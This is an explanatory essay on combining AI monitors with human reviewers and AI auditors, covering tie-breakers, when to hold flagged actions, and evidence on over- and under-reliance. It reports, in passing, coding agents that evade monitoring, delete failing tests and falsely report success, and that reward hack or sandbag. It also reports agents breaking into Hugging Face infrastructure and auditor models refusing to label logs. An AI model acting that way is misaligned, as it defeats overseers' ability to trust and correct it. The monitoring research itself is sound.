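| | Tie-breaker in the tree | Person who sees the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the AI when it is right | 71% | 34% |
| Rejects the AI's answer when it is wrong | 47% | 80% |

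People who have already formed a view tend to keep it, whether or not the AI is right. A tie-breaker has no earlier answer to defend, which made tie-breakers worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes. But the AI correctly disagreed with the first person in 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in only 13%, so the tree gained more than it lost.

The tree usually did better even when the AI's advice came with an explanation. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 versions, and the tree did better in 11 comparisons, about equally well in 2 and worse in 3. All three worse results came from a task that involved spotting fake hotel reviews. Asking a second person was little better than guessing on that task, because people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time.

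### How good the people have to be

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI, and assume that their errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability *ha*.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker is right, with probability *h*(1 − *a*)*h*.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tie-breaker is right, with probability (1 − *h*)*ah*.

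Adding these gives

accuracy = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *ah*(1 − *h*)

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time (56% + 9.8% + 16.8%), and 38% of cases go to the tie-breaker. If people are right only 55% of the time, the tree's accuracy falls to about 70%, and letting the AI decide alone would be better.

The break-even point has a simple form. The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so it beats the AI alone when two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI they are contradicting. That happens when

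(*h* / (1 − *h*))² > *a* / (1 − *a*)

An AI that is 80% accurate has 4 to 1 odds of being right, so each person needs odds better than 2 to 1, or accuracy above 67%. If the AI is 95% accurate, people need about 81%, and if it is 99% accurate, they need about 91%. So if an organisation keeps the same reviewers while its monitor improves, the tie-breaker may eventually make decisions worse.

Assuming independent errors overstates the tree's accuracy here. Averaged over the 10 datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time, and the figures for agreement and disagreement imply that people alone were right about 69% of the time. From those accuracies, the formula predicts that the tree would be right just over 80% of the time. Using the tie-breakers' actual success rates instead gives about 77%, the same as the AI alone, because the tie-breakers tended to be wrong on the same cases as the AI. The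 study is therefore good evidence that a tree is better than showing people the AI's advice, but weak evidence that it is better than letting the AI decide.

It also counts misses and false alarms equally, which is a problem when harm is rare. The tree caught a larger share of positive cases than giving advice did in every dataset, but it correctly cleared a larger share of negative ones in only half. Still, the tree ensures that at least one person has independently reached every final decision, a benefit that accuracy does not measure. Berger and colleagues also suggest that judging cases without the AI's help may protect people's skills.

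The main drawback of a third opinion is that it takes a second person's time. The share of cases needing a tie-break ranged from 22% for book reviews to 49% for hotel reviews. It would be far lower for most monitors, because both checkers clear nearly everything. In the coding example, they disagree on 7% of commands.

The tie-breaker sees only disputes, so an organisation can give the job to its best reviewer. In the five datasets that allowed it, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the least accurate third did 17 points better in the tree than with advice, and even the most accurate third did 5.6 points better. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, all three groups did slightly worse in the tree than with advice. Giving disputes to whoever is free could therefore waste most of the benefit.

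### What screening panels do with an AI's flag

Breast screening programmes have long used panels to settle disagreements between radiologists. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms separately. If either finds something suspicious, a panel decides whether to recall her for more tests (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

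The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial added an AI as another reader for nearly 55,000 women between April 2021 and June 2022. A panel of radiologists discussed about 5,500 flagged scans and recalled 1,348 women. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, then compared what happened to scans according to who had flagged them. The first two columns below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and multiplying them gives the third:

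| Who flagged the scan | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel recalled women flagged by one radiologist alone at three times the rate of women flagged by the AI alone. But among the women it recalled, those flagged by the AI alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer.

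Some of that difference could arise because the panel was pickier about the AI's flags. If it recalled women only for the most worrying flags, a high share of those women would have cancer. But being picky cannot raise the number of cancers found per 1,000 flagged scans, and that number was twice as high for scans that only the AI flagged. The panel probably recalled too few of these women. It is hard to say how many more it should have recalled, because nobody yet knew which of the others had cancer. The researchers planned to count the cancers that appeared later. They also point out that the panel may not have distrusted the AI, since the signs the AI picked up may be harder for a radiologist to see.

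The panel also seems to have made little use of the AI's clearances. When both radiologists flagged a scan that the AI had cleared, the panel recalled more than half of the women, and only one in 40 of them had cancer.

A panel like this is not an independent third opinion. German panels include the two original readers as well as a head radiologist, so a radiologist who flagged a scan can argue for that flag, but nobody has to argue for one raised by the AI. If Swedish panels work similarly, that could explain some of the difference in recalls, and a tie-breaker who had not already read the scan might do better.

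### Tie-breakers who know there is a dispute

The tie-breakers in the study by Berger and colleagues did not know they were breaking a tie, because the researchers combined the judgments afterwards. A real tie-breaker would usually know, and would see a much higher share of harmful cases than the first reviewers do.

People seem to become more suspicious when problems are more common in the cases they review. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists had flagged 34% of these scans in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists in the study, who read the same scans one after another without AI, flagged 59%. They caught 84% of the cancers instead of 64%, but also wrongly flagged 33% of the healthy women instead of 4%.

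Danish arbitrators, who decide disputed scans, show a similar pattern. According to *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, they caught 91.2% of the cancers that reached them but cleared only 52.5% of the healthy women. The first readers, who see every scan, caught 63.5% and cleared 97.7%.

The coding example assumed that the third reviewer would be as accurate on disputes as the first person was on ordinary commands. If the reviewer instead had the Danish arbitrators' error rates, the third-opinion rule would have about 6 misses and 330 false alarms, instead of 13 and 23. If each miss counts as 20 false alarms, the total would be about 450, which is well above the original estimate of 287 but still below the 695 for the best rule without a third reviewer. Even under this much more pessimistic assumption, a third opinion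 would be worthwhile if the burden of each review were less than about 0.35 of a false alarm, down from 0.58.

Using an AI to break ties would be cheaper, but the AI may just repeat what it has read. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested AI auditors that reviewed the work of chains of AI agents. The auditors were told that there might be no defect and that reporting none was a correct answer. In chains of Claude models, the auditor still blamed an agent in 62.6% of the faultless cases in which an agent had already raised a false alarm, compared with only 40.4% of the cases with a real defect.

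The tie-breaker, whether a person or an AI, should therefore see the evidence but not the earlier verdicts. If a developer says that a database is a disposable copy she made that morning, the tie-breaker needs to know, because her claim is evidence that somebody can check. They don't need to know that the monitor rated the command as dangerous until they have recorded their own answer.

An organisation can also use an AI as an extra objector instead of a tie-breaker, which affects workload very differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a programme where a scan went to a panel if either of two radiologists or the AI flagged it. The AI found 10 of the 115 cancers that both radiologists had missed. To find them, the panel discussed 861 more scans and recalled 149 more women, or about 86 discussions and 15 recalls for each extra cancer. That much extra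 work may well be worthwhile for finding cancer, but it would not be for a monitor that mostly catches untidy code.

### Going ahead and checking later

One reason to let disputed actions go ahead is that the monitor's lone flags are rarely right. In the coding example, only about one in 19 is correct, and the share would be much smaller if harm were rarer.

The system or person being monitored may also have a good reason that the monitor cannot see. A coding agent has often read files that the monitor has not, and a customer knows why they are buying something. Asking for that reason takes time, and the monitor may be designed to ignore the answer, as Claude Code's classifier ignores the agent's explanations.

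Reviewing a command after it runs can even produce better decisions, because the reviewer can check which files changed and whether the program still works instead of having to predict what the command will do. If the developer can restore the old version in a few seconds, there is little reason to make the agent wait for a prediction.

Checking later also saves reviewers' time, because they can choose which disputes to read and skip most of them. At three minutes each, settling all 707 disputes in the coding example would take about 35 hours, and a more serious dispute may be waiting while a reviewer reads one about renaming a file.

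Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied how to make that kind of choice, using peer review of scientific papers. An AI scored 3,408 papers on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers asked which aspects a human should also score to best predict a paper's overall rating. Human scores on three well-chosen aspects predicted it almost as well as human scores on all ten. The best aspects were those where the AI's score left a lot of uncertainty about the human's and that uncertainty affected the overall rating. Choosing the aspects where AI and human scores differed most worked much worse, because an AI that always scores too high by the same amount will constantly differ from people but is easy to correct.

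Another AI had extracted the human scores from existing reviews, so the exact results may be optimistic. But the point about predictable disagreement applies to monitors too. If a monitor always flags a type of command that people always approve, continuing to review those disputes wastes time, and it would be better to write a rule for that type of command.

The obvious objection to going ahead is that serious misbehaviour may not be so rare. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of them and misrepresenting their success in around another 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. The rate per command must be much lower, because a session can contain hundreds of commands.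 Many of the cases would also be easy to reverse if someone noticed. But an agent that claims success gives its user a reason not to check, so going ahead without any later check is a bad default.

### What AI auditors find afterwards

If reviewers don't have time to read every dispute before an action, they won't have time to read every record afterwards, so companies increasingly use AI to audit the logs. In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported a discouraging 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The underlying study was an October post by Hall and Thompson (2026), *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

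They used logs that METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, had collected from AI agents working on software and research tasks. METR's reviewers had labelled a subset of the 10,919 logs by hand. Some contained reward hacking, where an agent cheats on a task, for example by altering the program that scores its work. Others contained sandbagging, where an agent deliberately does badly. METR found that the best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless logs.

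Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models as auditors. At the same false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. These catch rates may be too high, because METR had instructed agents to misbehave in most of the sandbagging cases, and it warns that such examples are often obvious.

How many false alarms there are for each real catch depends mainly on the base rate. Suppose an auditor catches 98% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of harmless logs. For 100,000 logs, the results would be:

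| Share of logs with misbehaviour | Real catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 |

A ratio of 3,000 to 2,000 would correspond to a base rate of about 3%. METR cautions that the share of misbehaviour in its dataset is not a meaningful measure of the base rate, because of biases in how it selected the logs. A company would have to find its own base rate to predict its ratio.

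These false alarms do less harm if the actions go ahead and an auditor flags them afterwards. Flagging 4,900 harmless actions wastes the reviewers' time, but a monitor that held them would also delay everyone who needed those actions. The misses and the delays in catching harm are a bigger problem for going ahead, and Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

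They do consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, even when most flags are false. If the auditor in the table flags 6.86% of all logs, subtracting the 5% false alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the detection and false alarm rates (98% − 5%) gives a base rate of 2%, without anyone reading a log. But this requires an accurate false alarm rate. If the true rate were 4%, the same flags would imply a base rate of about 3%. So a company would still need people to label a sample of its own logs to measure the false alarm rate.

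Later checks can also be expensive when something goes badly wrong. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal security tests broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI to help them examine about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long. According to Hall and Thompson, the investigators warned that one of the models "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) argues that rare audits can deter misconduct only if the evidence survives until somebody looks.

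### When to hold and when to proceed

Whether to hold a disputed action depends on how much harm it could do, how much of that harm could be undone, and what would be lost by waiting. The cost rule from the coding example can include all three.

As before, let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful and *r* the cost of a miss, counting the cost of wrongly blocking an action for good as 1. Let *u* be the share of the harm that a later check could undo, and *d* the cost of delaying a harmless action until a reviewer decides. Assume for now that the reviewer always answers and is always right. Holding the action then costs *d*(1 − *p*) on average, and letting it go ahead costs *pr*(1 − *u*). Holding is cheaper when

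*r*(1 − *u*) > *d*(1 − *p*) / *p*

The left-hand side is the irreversible harm, and the right-hand side is the odds that the action is harmless multiplied by the loss from the delay.

For commands that only the monitor flags in the coding example, the odds are about 18 to 1. If a short delay costs a tenth as much as a permanent block, a command is worth holding when its irreversible harm is above 1.8. But blocking it permanently is worthwhile only when that harm is above 18. Between these two figures, a command is worth delaying but not worth giving up. Some made-up examples:

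| Disputed command | Harm (*r*) | Share a later check could undo (*u*) | Irreversible harm | Meanwhile | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file with a saved history | 20 | 95% | 1 | Proceed | Already done; check later |
| Change settings that a team shares | 20 | 50% | 10 | Hold | Release, then check |
| Delete a live database with no backup | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | Hold | Keep blocked |

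You can often change *u* instead of arguing about *p*. If the agent backs up the database before deleting it, or moves files to a folder that empties after 30 days, a serious dispute becomes minor. This is usually easier than getting a third opinion, and it works even if everybody is wrong about the command.

The harm from delay can also grow until holding an action becomes pointless. A payment that arrives after a deadline may be worthless to the customer. At a child-welfare hotline, the urgent action is the investigation, so holding it while two people argue could leave a child in danger. The rule still works in such cases, but the organisation has to be clear about which action it is delaying and who suffers from the delay.

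A company will rarely know *p* exactly, but it often does not need to. If the base rate in the coding example were ten times lower, the two thresholds would rise to about 18 and 181. The database command would still be worth holding and blocking, and the file edit would still go ahead. Only the change to shared settings would be treated differently, because it would no longer be worth holding.

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to decide which cases need further review. They study how to place kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, where nearly 30% of those recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. Doctors normally offer a kidney to patients in waiting-list order, but the organ deteriorates while they search. Offering it out of order may save it, but it passes over people with higher priority.

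The researchers treated wasting a kidney as twice as bad as passing over the waiting list unnecessarily. Under that weighting, keeping to the list is best when the chance of an early acceptance is at least two-thirds. Their system calculates a range for that chance and acts only if the whole range lies on one side of two-thirds. If the range includes two-thirds, or two models reach opposite conclusions, it refers the case for review. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, it decided 93.5% of cases and referred 6.5%. Another model stood in for the human reviewers, so the test does not show how many kidneys would have spoiled while people deliberated.

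A simpler approach is to hold an action whenever the monitor's confidence is low, but this can fail when circumstances change. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that acting only on more confident predictions steadily improves accuracy if and only if the system is never more accurate within a range of confidence than above it. When uncertainty came from a lack of data, as with new users of a film-recommendation service, this condition nearly held. When it came from changing tastes, a confidence score based on the amount of past data was no better than choosing at random. A monitor that has seen thousands of an agent's commands might be similarly overconfident the week after the agent gets new tools. Doku recommends checking the condition on data the system was not trained on before relying on its confidence.

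### When nobody answers in time

Every hold needs a deadline and a specified outcome if the deadline passes. Without a deadline, a hold amounts to a block, and if approval is automatic at the deadline, the hold only delays the action.

A reviewer's silence usually isn't evidence of whether the action is harmful, so the outcome should be the same as under the cost rule without a reviewer. The last column of the table of commands is based on this. The database command stays blocked because its irreversible harm is above 18, and the settings change goes ahead because its harm is below that.

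Holding an action that will go ahead anyway is only worthwhile if somebody is likely to answer. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer answers before the deadline. The delay costs the same as before, but it prevents harm only in that share of cases, so the condition becomes

*qr*(1 − *u*) > *d*(1 − *p*) / *p*

If reviewers answer half the time, the threshold for holding a command rises from 1.8 to 3.6. If they answer a tenth of the time, it rises to 18, which is also the threshold for a permanent block. No command is worth holding temporarily in that case, so the company should either block it or let it run. An agent that works overnight while its only reviewer sleeps is in roughly this position.

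Automated reviewers can fail to answer too. Hall and Thompson tried to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, but both models refused to label the logs. If a company treats a refusal as an objection, its false alarms can rise sharply, as they did when Yang and colleagues switched Claude Code's classifier to a stronger model. If it treats a refusal as approval, a fault in the reviewer disables the check. It makes more sense to treat a refusal as no answer and pass the case to a different reviewer if there is time.

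The deadline should depend on how quickly the delay becomes harmful. The person waiting should know the deadline and what will happen when it passes, so they can supply missing evidence or find a safer way to do the same thing. For the most harmful actions, silence should never count as approval, partly because somebody could overload the reviewers on purpose. For other actions, a company can estimate *q* by recording how many holds expire without an answer, and stop holding actions that its reviewers rarely get to.

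## Whether people can tell when the monitor is wrong

The rule for holding a disputed action assumed a reviewer who is always right, but real reviewers make mistakes. However good they are at the task, letting them overrule a monitor improves decisions only if they can recognise when it is wrong. A radiologist who reads scans well gains nothing from good software if she never accepts its corrections, and bad software makes her readings worse if she defers to it whenever they disagree.

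### Accuracy and discernment

Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

People who have some ability to tell when an AI is wrong can still do worse than if they had always followed it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they had some sense of when to distrust it. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so about two-thirds of the overrides were mistakes. Participants made the right decision 64% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have reached by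 always agreeing with the AI.

The more accurate a monitor is, the better reviewers must be at telling its wrong advice from its right advice for their overrides to help. If both kinds of error matter equally, reviewers must be more likely to override wrong advice than right advice, by a factor greater than the odds that the advice is right. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, that factor must be above 3, and these participants managed 1.4. For an AI that is right 96% of the time, it must be above 24.

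People who are good at a task aren't necessarily good at telling when an AI is wrong about it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament in which teams of experienced players answered each bonus question, saw suggestions from two AIs and then gave a final answer. A team's skill at answering did not predict how well it used the suggestions. Middling teams struck the best balance, while some strong teams rejected too much good advice and some weak ones accepted too much bad advice. There were only nine teams, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

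### An AI that gradually failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues report a trial of what happens when a reliable AI starts to fail. They recruited 48 people whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI.

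The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

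In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they disagreed with it. They agreed with it 42% of the time, even though it had been getting worse for 30 recordings.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible tests of successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first test when the AI was good. In the first block, it was right 90% of the time and they were right 81% of the time. They failed the second test in the other three blocks, where they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

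Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, a common remedy for over-reliance because it makes people examine the evidence themselves. It did not help here. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, while those who saw the recommendation first were right 65% of the time.

Their initial answers showed no significant loss of accuracy over the four blocks, so their hearing was not the problem. But they lost confidence in those answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to question themselves instead of the machine. This seems plausible, because the procedure never revealed the right answers, and without them a run of disagreements looks the same whether the person or the AI is failing.

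The difference between the two groups may not replicate, because each had only 24 people. The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so the AI's errors may not explain all of that block's results. Few real systems fall from 90% accuracy to zero in 40 cases. A slower decline would probably be even harder to notice, although a doctor with a real patient would have more evidence than a recording.

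The researchers conclude that hospitals and developers should watch for malfunctions too, since they can see patterns across many cases. But a hospital that tracked only how often the AI raised a flag would have seen almost no sign of the failure, because the AI called 6, 7, 6 and then 5 recordings abnormal in successive sets of ten. Regularly testing the AI on recordings with known diagnoses would have exposed the failure.

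### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

The heart-sound trial cannot show whether people deferred to the AI because it was an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*). Each teacher saw one student exercise, a list that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed that mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

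The proposed mark was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair mark. A larger gap means the teacher corrected less of the error.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark |
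|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference was 0.20 points. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, it was 0.30 points, the figure that Goulas and colleagues report as a 22% increase. The label had no statistically significant effect on corrections to lenient marks, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In an analysis of harsh and lenient marks together, the label's effect was significantly larger for harsh ones.

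The existing mark influenced teachers more than the label saying who had given it. Under each label, teachers left about half of the error in place in the harsh version and about 60% in the lenient one, even though they could work out the fair mark from the list. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to any earlier verdict. In the lenient version, some teachers may also have been reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10.

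Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect to teachers thinking a strict AI is more competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. They also asked about competence only after teachers had chosen a mark, so the answers could partly be justifications for that mark. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that people comfortable with software are better at overruling it.

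A harsh mark is like a false alarm because it counts against someone who did better than the mark indicates. If the result also holds for monitors, reviewers would be slower to dismiss a false alarm from software than the same one from a colleague.

### Seven clinical studies and the dominance trap

Doctors often have the opposite problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes them as frequently dismissing accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. The data that Campagner and colleagues used to illustrate their theorem about when a pair beats both of its members show how costly this can be. In seven clinical studies, doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns below follow from the counts of each outcome:

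| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart rhythms (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
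| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |

In the last three studies, doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, and the doctor-AI pair was more accurate than either. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the pair fell in between. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They argue that when the AI is much stronger, people can come to rely on it and stop catching its mistakes.

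The counts don't fit that explanation well. If a strong AI kept doctors from correcting it, they would have given up many right answers in the four studies where the pair fell short, but they rarely did. In the MRI study, doctors kept 202 of the 223 right answers that the AI contradicted. But they also kept 238 of the 284 wrong answers that it contradicted, so their main problem was relying on the AI too little.

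Two of the endoscopy studies, both from the same project, suggest a simpler explanation, which is that sticking to one's own answer does much more damage when that answer is usually the wrong one. Doctors used the AI slightly worse in the colitis study than in the bleeding study, both keeping more wrong answers and giving up more right ones. Yet doctor and AI together did better than either alone in the colitis study, but not in the bleeding study. In the colitis study, only the doctor was initially right in 635 cases and only the AI in 519. In the bleeding study, the figures were 485 and 1,025.

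A stronger AI can therefore make it harder for the pair to outperform the AI alone, even if people behave as before. Campagner and colleagues recommend keeping people actively involved, for example by asking for their judgement before showing them the AI's. All seven studies already did that, but the doctors in the four unsuccessful ones needed to accept more of the AI's corrections. The heart-sound trial is better evidence for the trap they describe, because its participants abandoned right answers for an AI they believed was excellent.

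People working with a strong AI can still do better than the AI alone. In the quiz tournament, teams alone were right on 43% of the bonus questions, a randomly chosen AI on 59%, and the teams with their AIs on 82%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored 78%. One reason may be that on about half of the questions the players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. Knowing they were unsure probably made it easier for them to accept help than it was for a doctor who had just committed to a diagnosis.

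### What makes people follow or resist

Several conditions seem to affect whether people who work with AI rely on it too much or too little, and neither tendency is fixed, even among doctors. The evidence is much better for some conditions than for others.

The strongest evidence concerns feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI programmed to argue for either right or wrong answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the AI that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. People started out trusting the AI and needed evidence to stop. Participants in the heart-sound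 trial never got that evidence.

Feedback may also help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies in which, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Participants were told the outcomes in only 10 of the studies, which tended to have better results. The difference was tentative, and no study had assigned feedback at random. Still, much of the pessimistic evidence comes from people who had no chance to learn from feedback.

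Reviewers often have little chance to learn whether a monitor was wrong. If they uphold a block, the command never runs, and nobody finds out whether it was harmless. Planting test cases with known answers, as airport security does, would show reviewers when they had blocked a harmless command or allowed a harmful one.

The effect of judging first seems to depend on confidence. In most of the clinical studies, doctors who had committed to an answer defended it, as did the people who saw AI advice in the tie-breaker experiments. Participants in the heart-sound trial also committed to an answer, but gave it up because they had begun to doubt themselves. Asking people to judge first therefore gives them a position to defend, but doesn't ensure that they defend it in the right cases.

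The AI label can increase deference, as it did for harsh marks in the grading experiment. Jones and colleagues also found that participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. That comparison is weaker evidence of the label's effect, because the AIs may have argued better.

People are also worse at finding errors when errors are rare. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on baggage and mammogram screening in which people miss more targets when targets make up a tenth or less of what they see. The tie-breaker in the coding example would have this problem, since only about 5% of the disputed commands are harmful. But in the paper's own experiment, with 226 people sorting pictures of galaxies, participants made more mistakes on the common type when the mix was lopsided, apparently because they expected a more even split. A reviewer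 who has just allowed 20 wrongly flagged commands might similarly block the next harmless one because another false alarm seems unlikely.

Recent failures can make people more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults passed the automatic checks, which is equivalent to a monitor missing them. Participants caught 12 of 24 such faults immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these samples are small. Overall, participants caught 28 of 71 and were highly confident in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. A reviewer's confidence is therefore little help in deciding which approvals to check again.

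The evidence on workload is the weakest, even though workload is central to the argument about approval fatigue. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. In the coding study, participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the hidden fault, and people interviewed beforehand said they checked less when rushed. None of this shows how many reviews a person can do before their judgement suffers, which would require a study that assigns workloads at random.

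Higher stakes may help people tell when the monitor is wrong. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake were more likely to override AI advice and gave more accurate answers, though they were still less willing to admit ignorance than people who got no advice. This is some reason to expect developers protecting their own databases to do better than the paid testers in Anthropic's study.

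Experience helps people tell when an AI is wrong, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

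### What a trial would need to measure

An organisation choosing a default could be misled if it measures only how often people decide correctly, because that figure can rise while people catch fewer of the AI's errors. This happened in the used-car experiment. Participants who saw separate assessments of the photos and the specifications, with explanations, made the right decision 67% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only the overall advice. But they were also more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They followed 77% of its right advice, compared with 68%, and overrode 35% of its wrong advice, compared with 44%.

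*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) recommends measuring how often the person and the AI together detect a problem, how correlated their errors are, and how closely people follow the AI. To choose a default, an organisation also needs to measure separately how people respond to false alarms and how they respond to real ones.

As before, letting reviewers release flagged actions does more good than harm only if the number of false alarms they release for each real one exceeds the cost ratio, *r*. If the monitor raises *k* false alarms for every real one, and reviewers release a share *f* of the false alarms and a share *t* of the real ones, the condition is

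*f* / *t* > *r* / *k*

In the coding example, *k* is 5.5 and the person's ratio of *f* to *t* is about 3.3. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio has to be above 18, so a reviewer who releases 90% of false alarms could release no more than 5% of real ones.

Showing this requires a fairly large trial. Even if reviewers released none of the real alarms, the organisation would need about 60 of them to be 95% confident that the true release rate was below 5%. In the coding example, 60 real alarms would take about 6,700 commands, and reviewers would also have to read about 330 false alarms.

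Planting more harmful commands would speed up the trial, but it could make reviewers more suspicious than they would be at work. The trial should therefore keep harmful commands close to their normal frequency, or at least test whether a higher frequency changes the results. It should also use the organisation's own reviewers, with their usual workload and the feedback they will normally get.

The researchers would need to assign cases at random to the monitor alone, the person alone and each way of combining them. Otherwise people might send the most dangerous work to manual review, which is the problem with Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. The researchers should also make the monitor worse partway through without telling the reviewers, because a trial with a monitor that always works properly cannot show whether people would notice if it got worse.

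If reviewers catch many of the monitor's misses but also dismiss many correct alarms, they should be able to stop actions but not approve ones the monitor has flagged. If they do well at both, they can make the final decision. If they don't notice when the monitor gets worse, the organisation should regularly test it on cases with known answers, whichever default it chooses.

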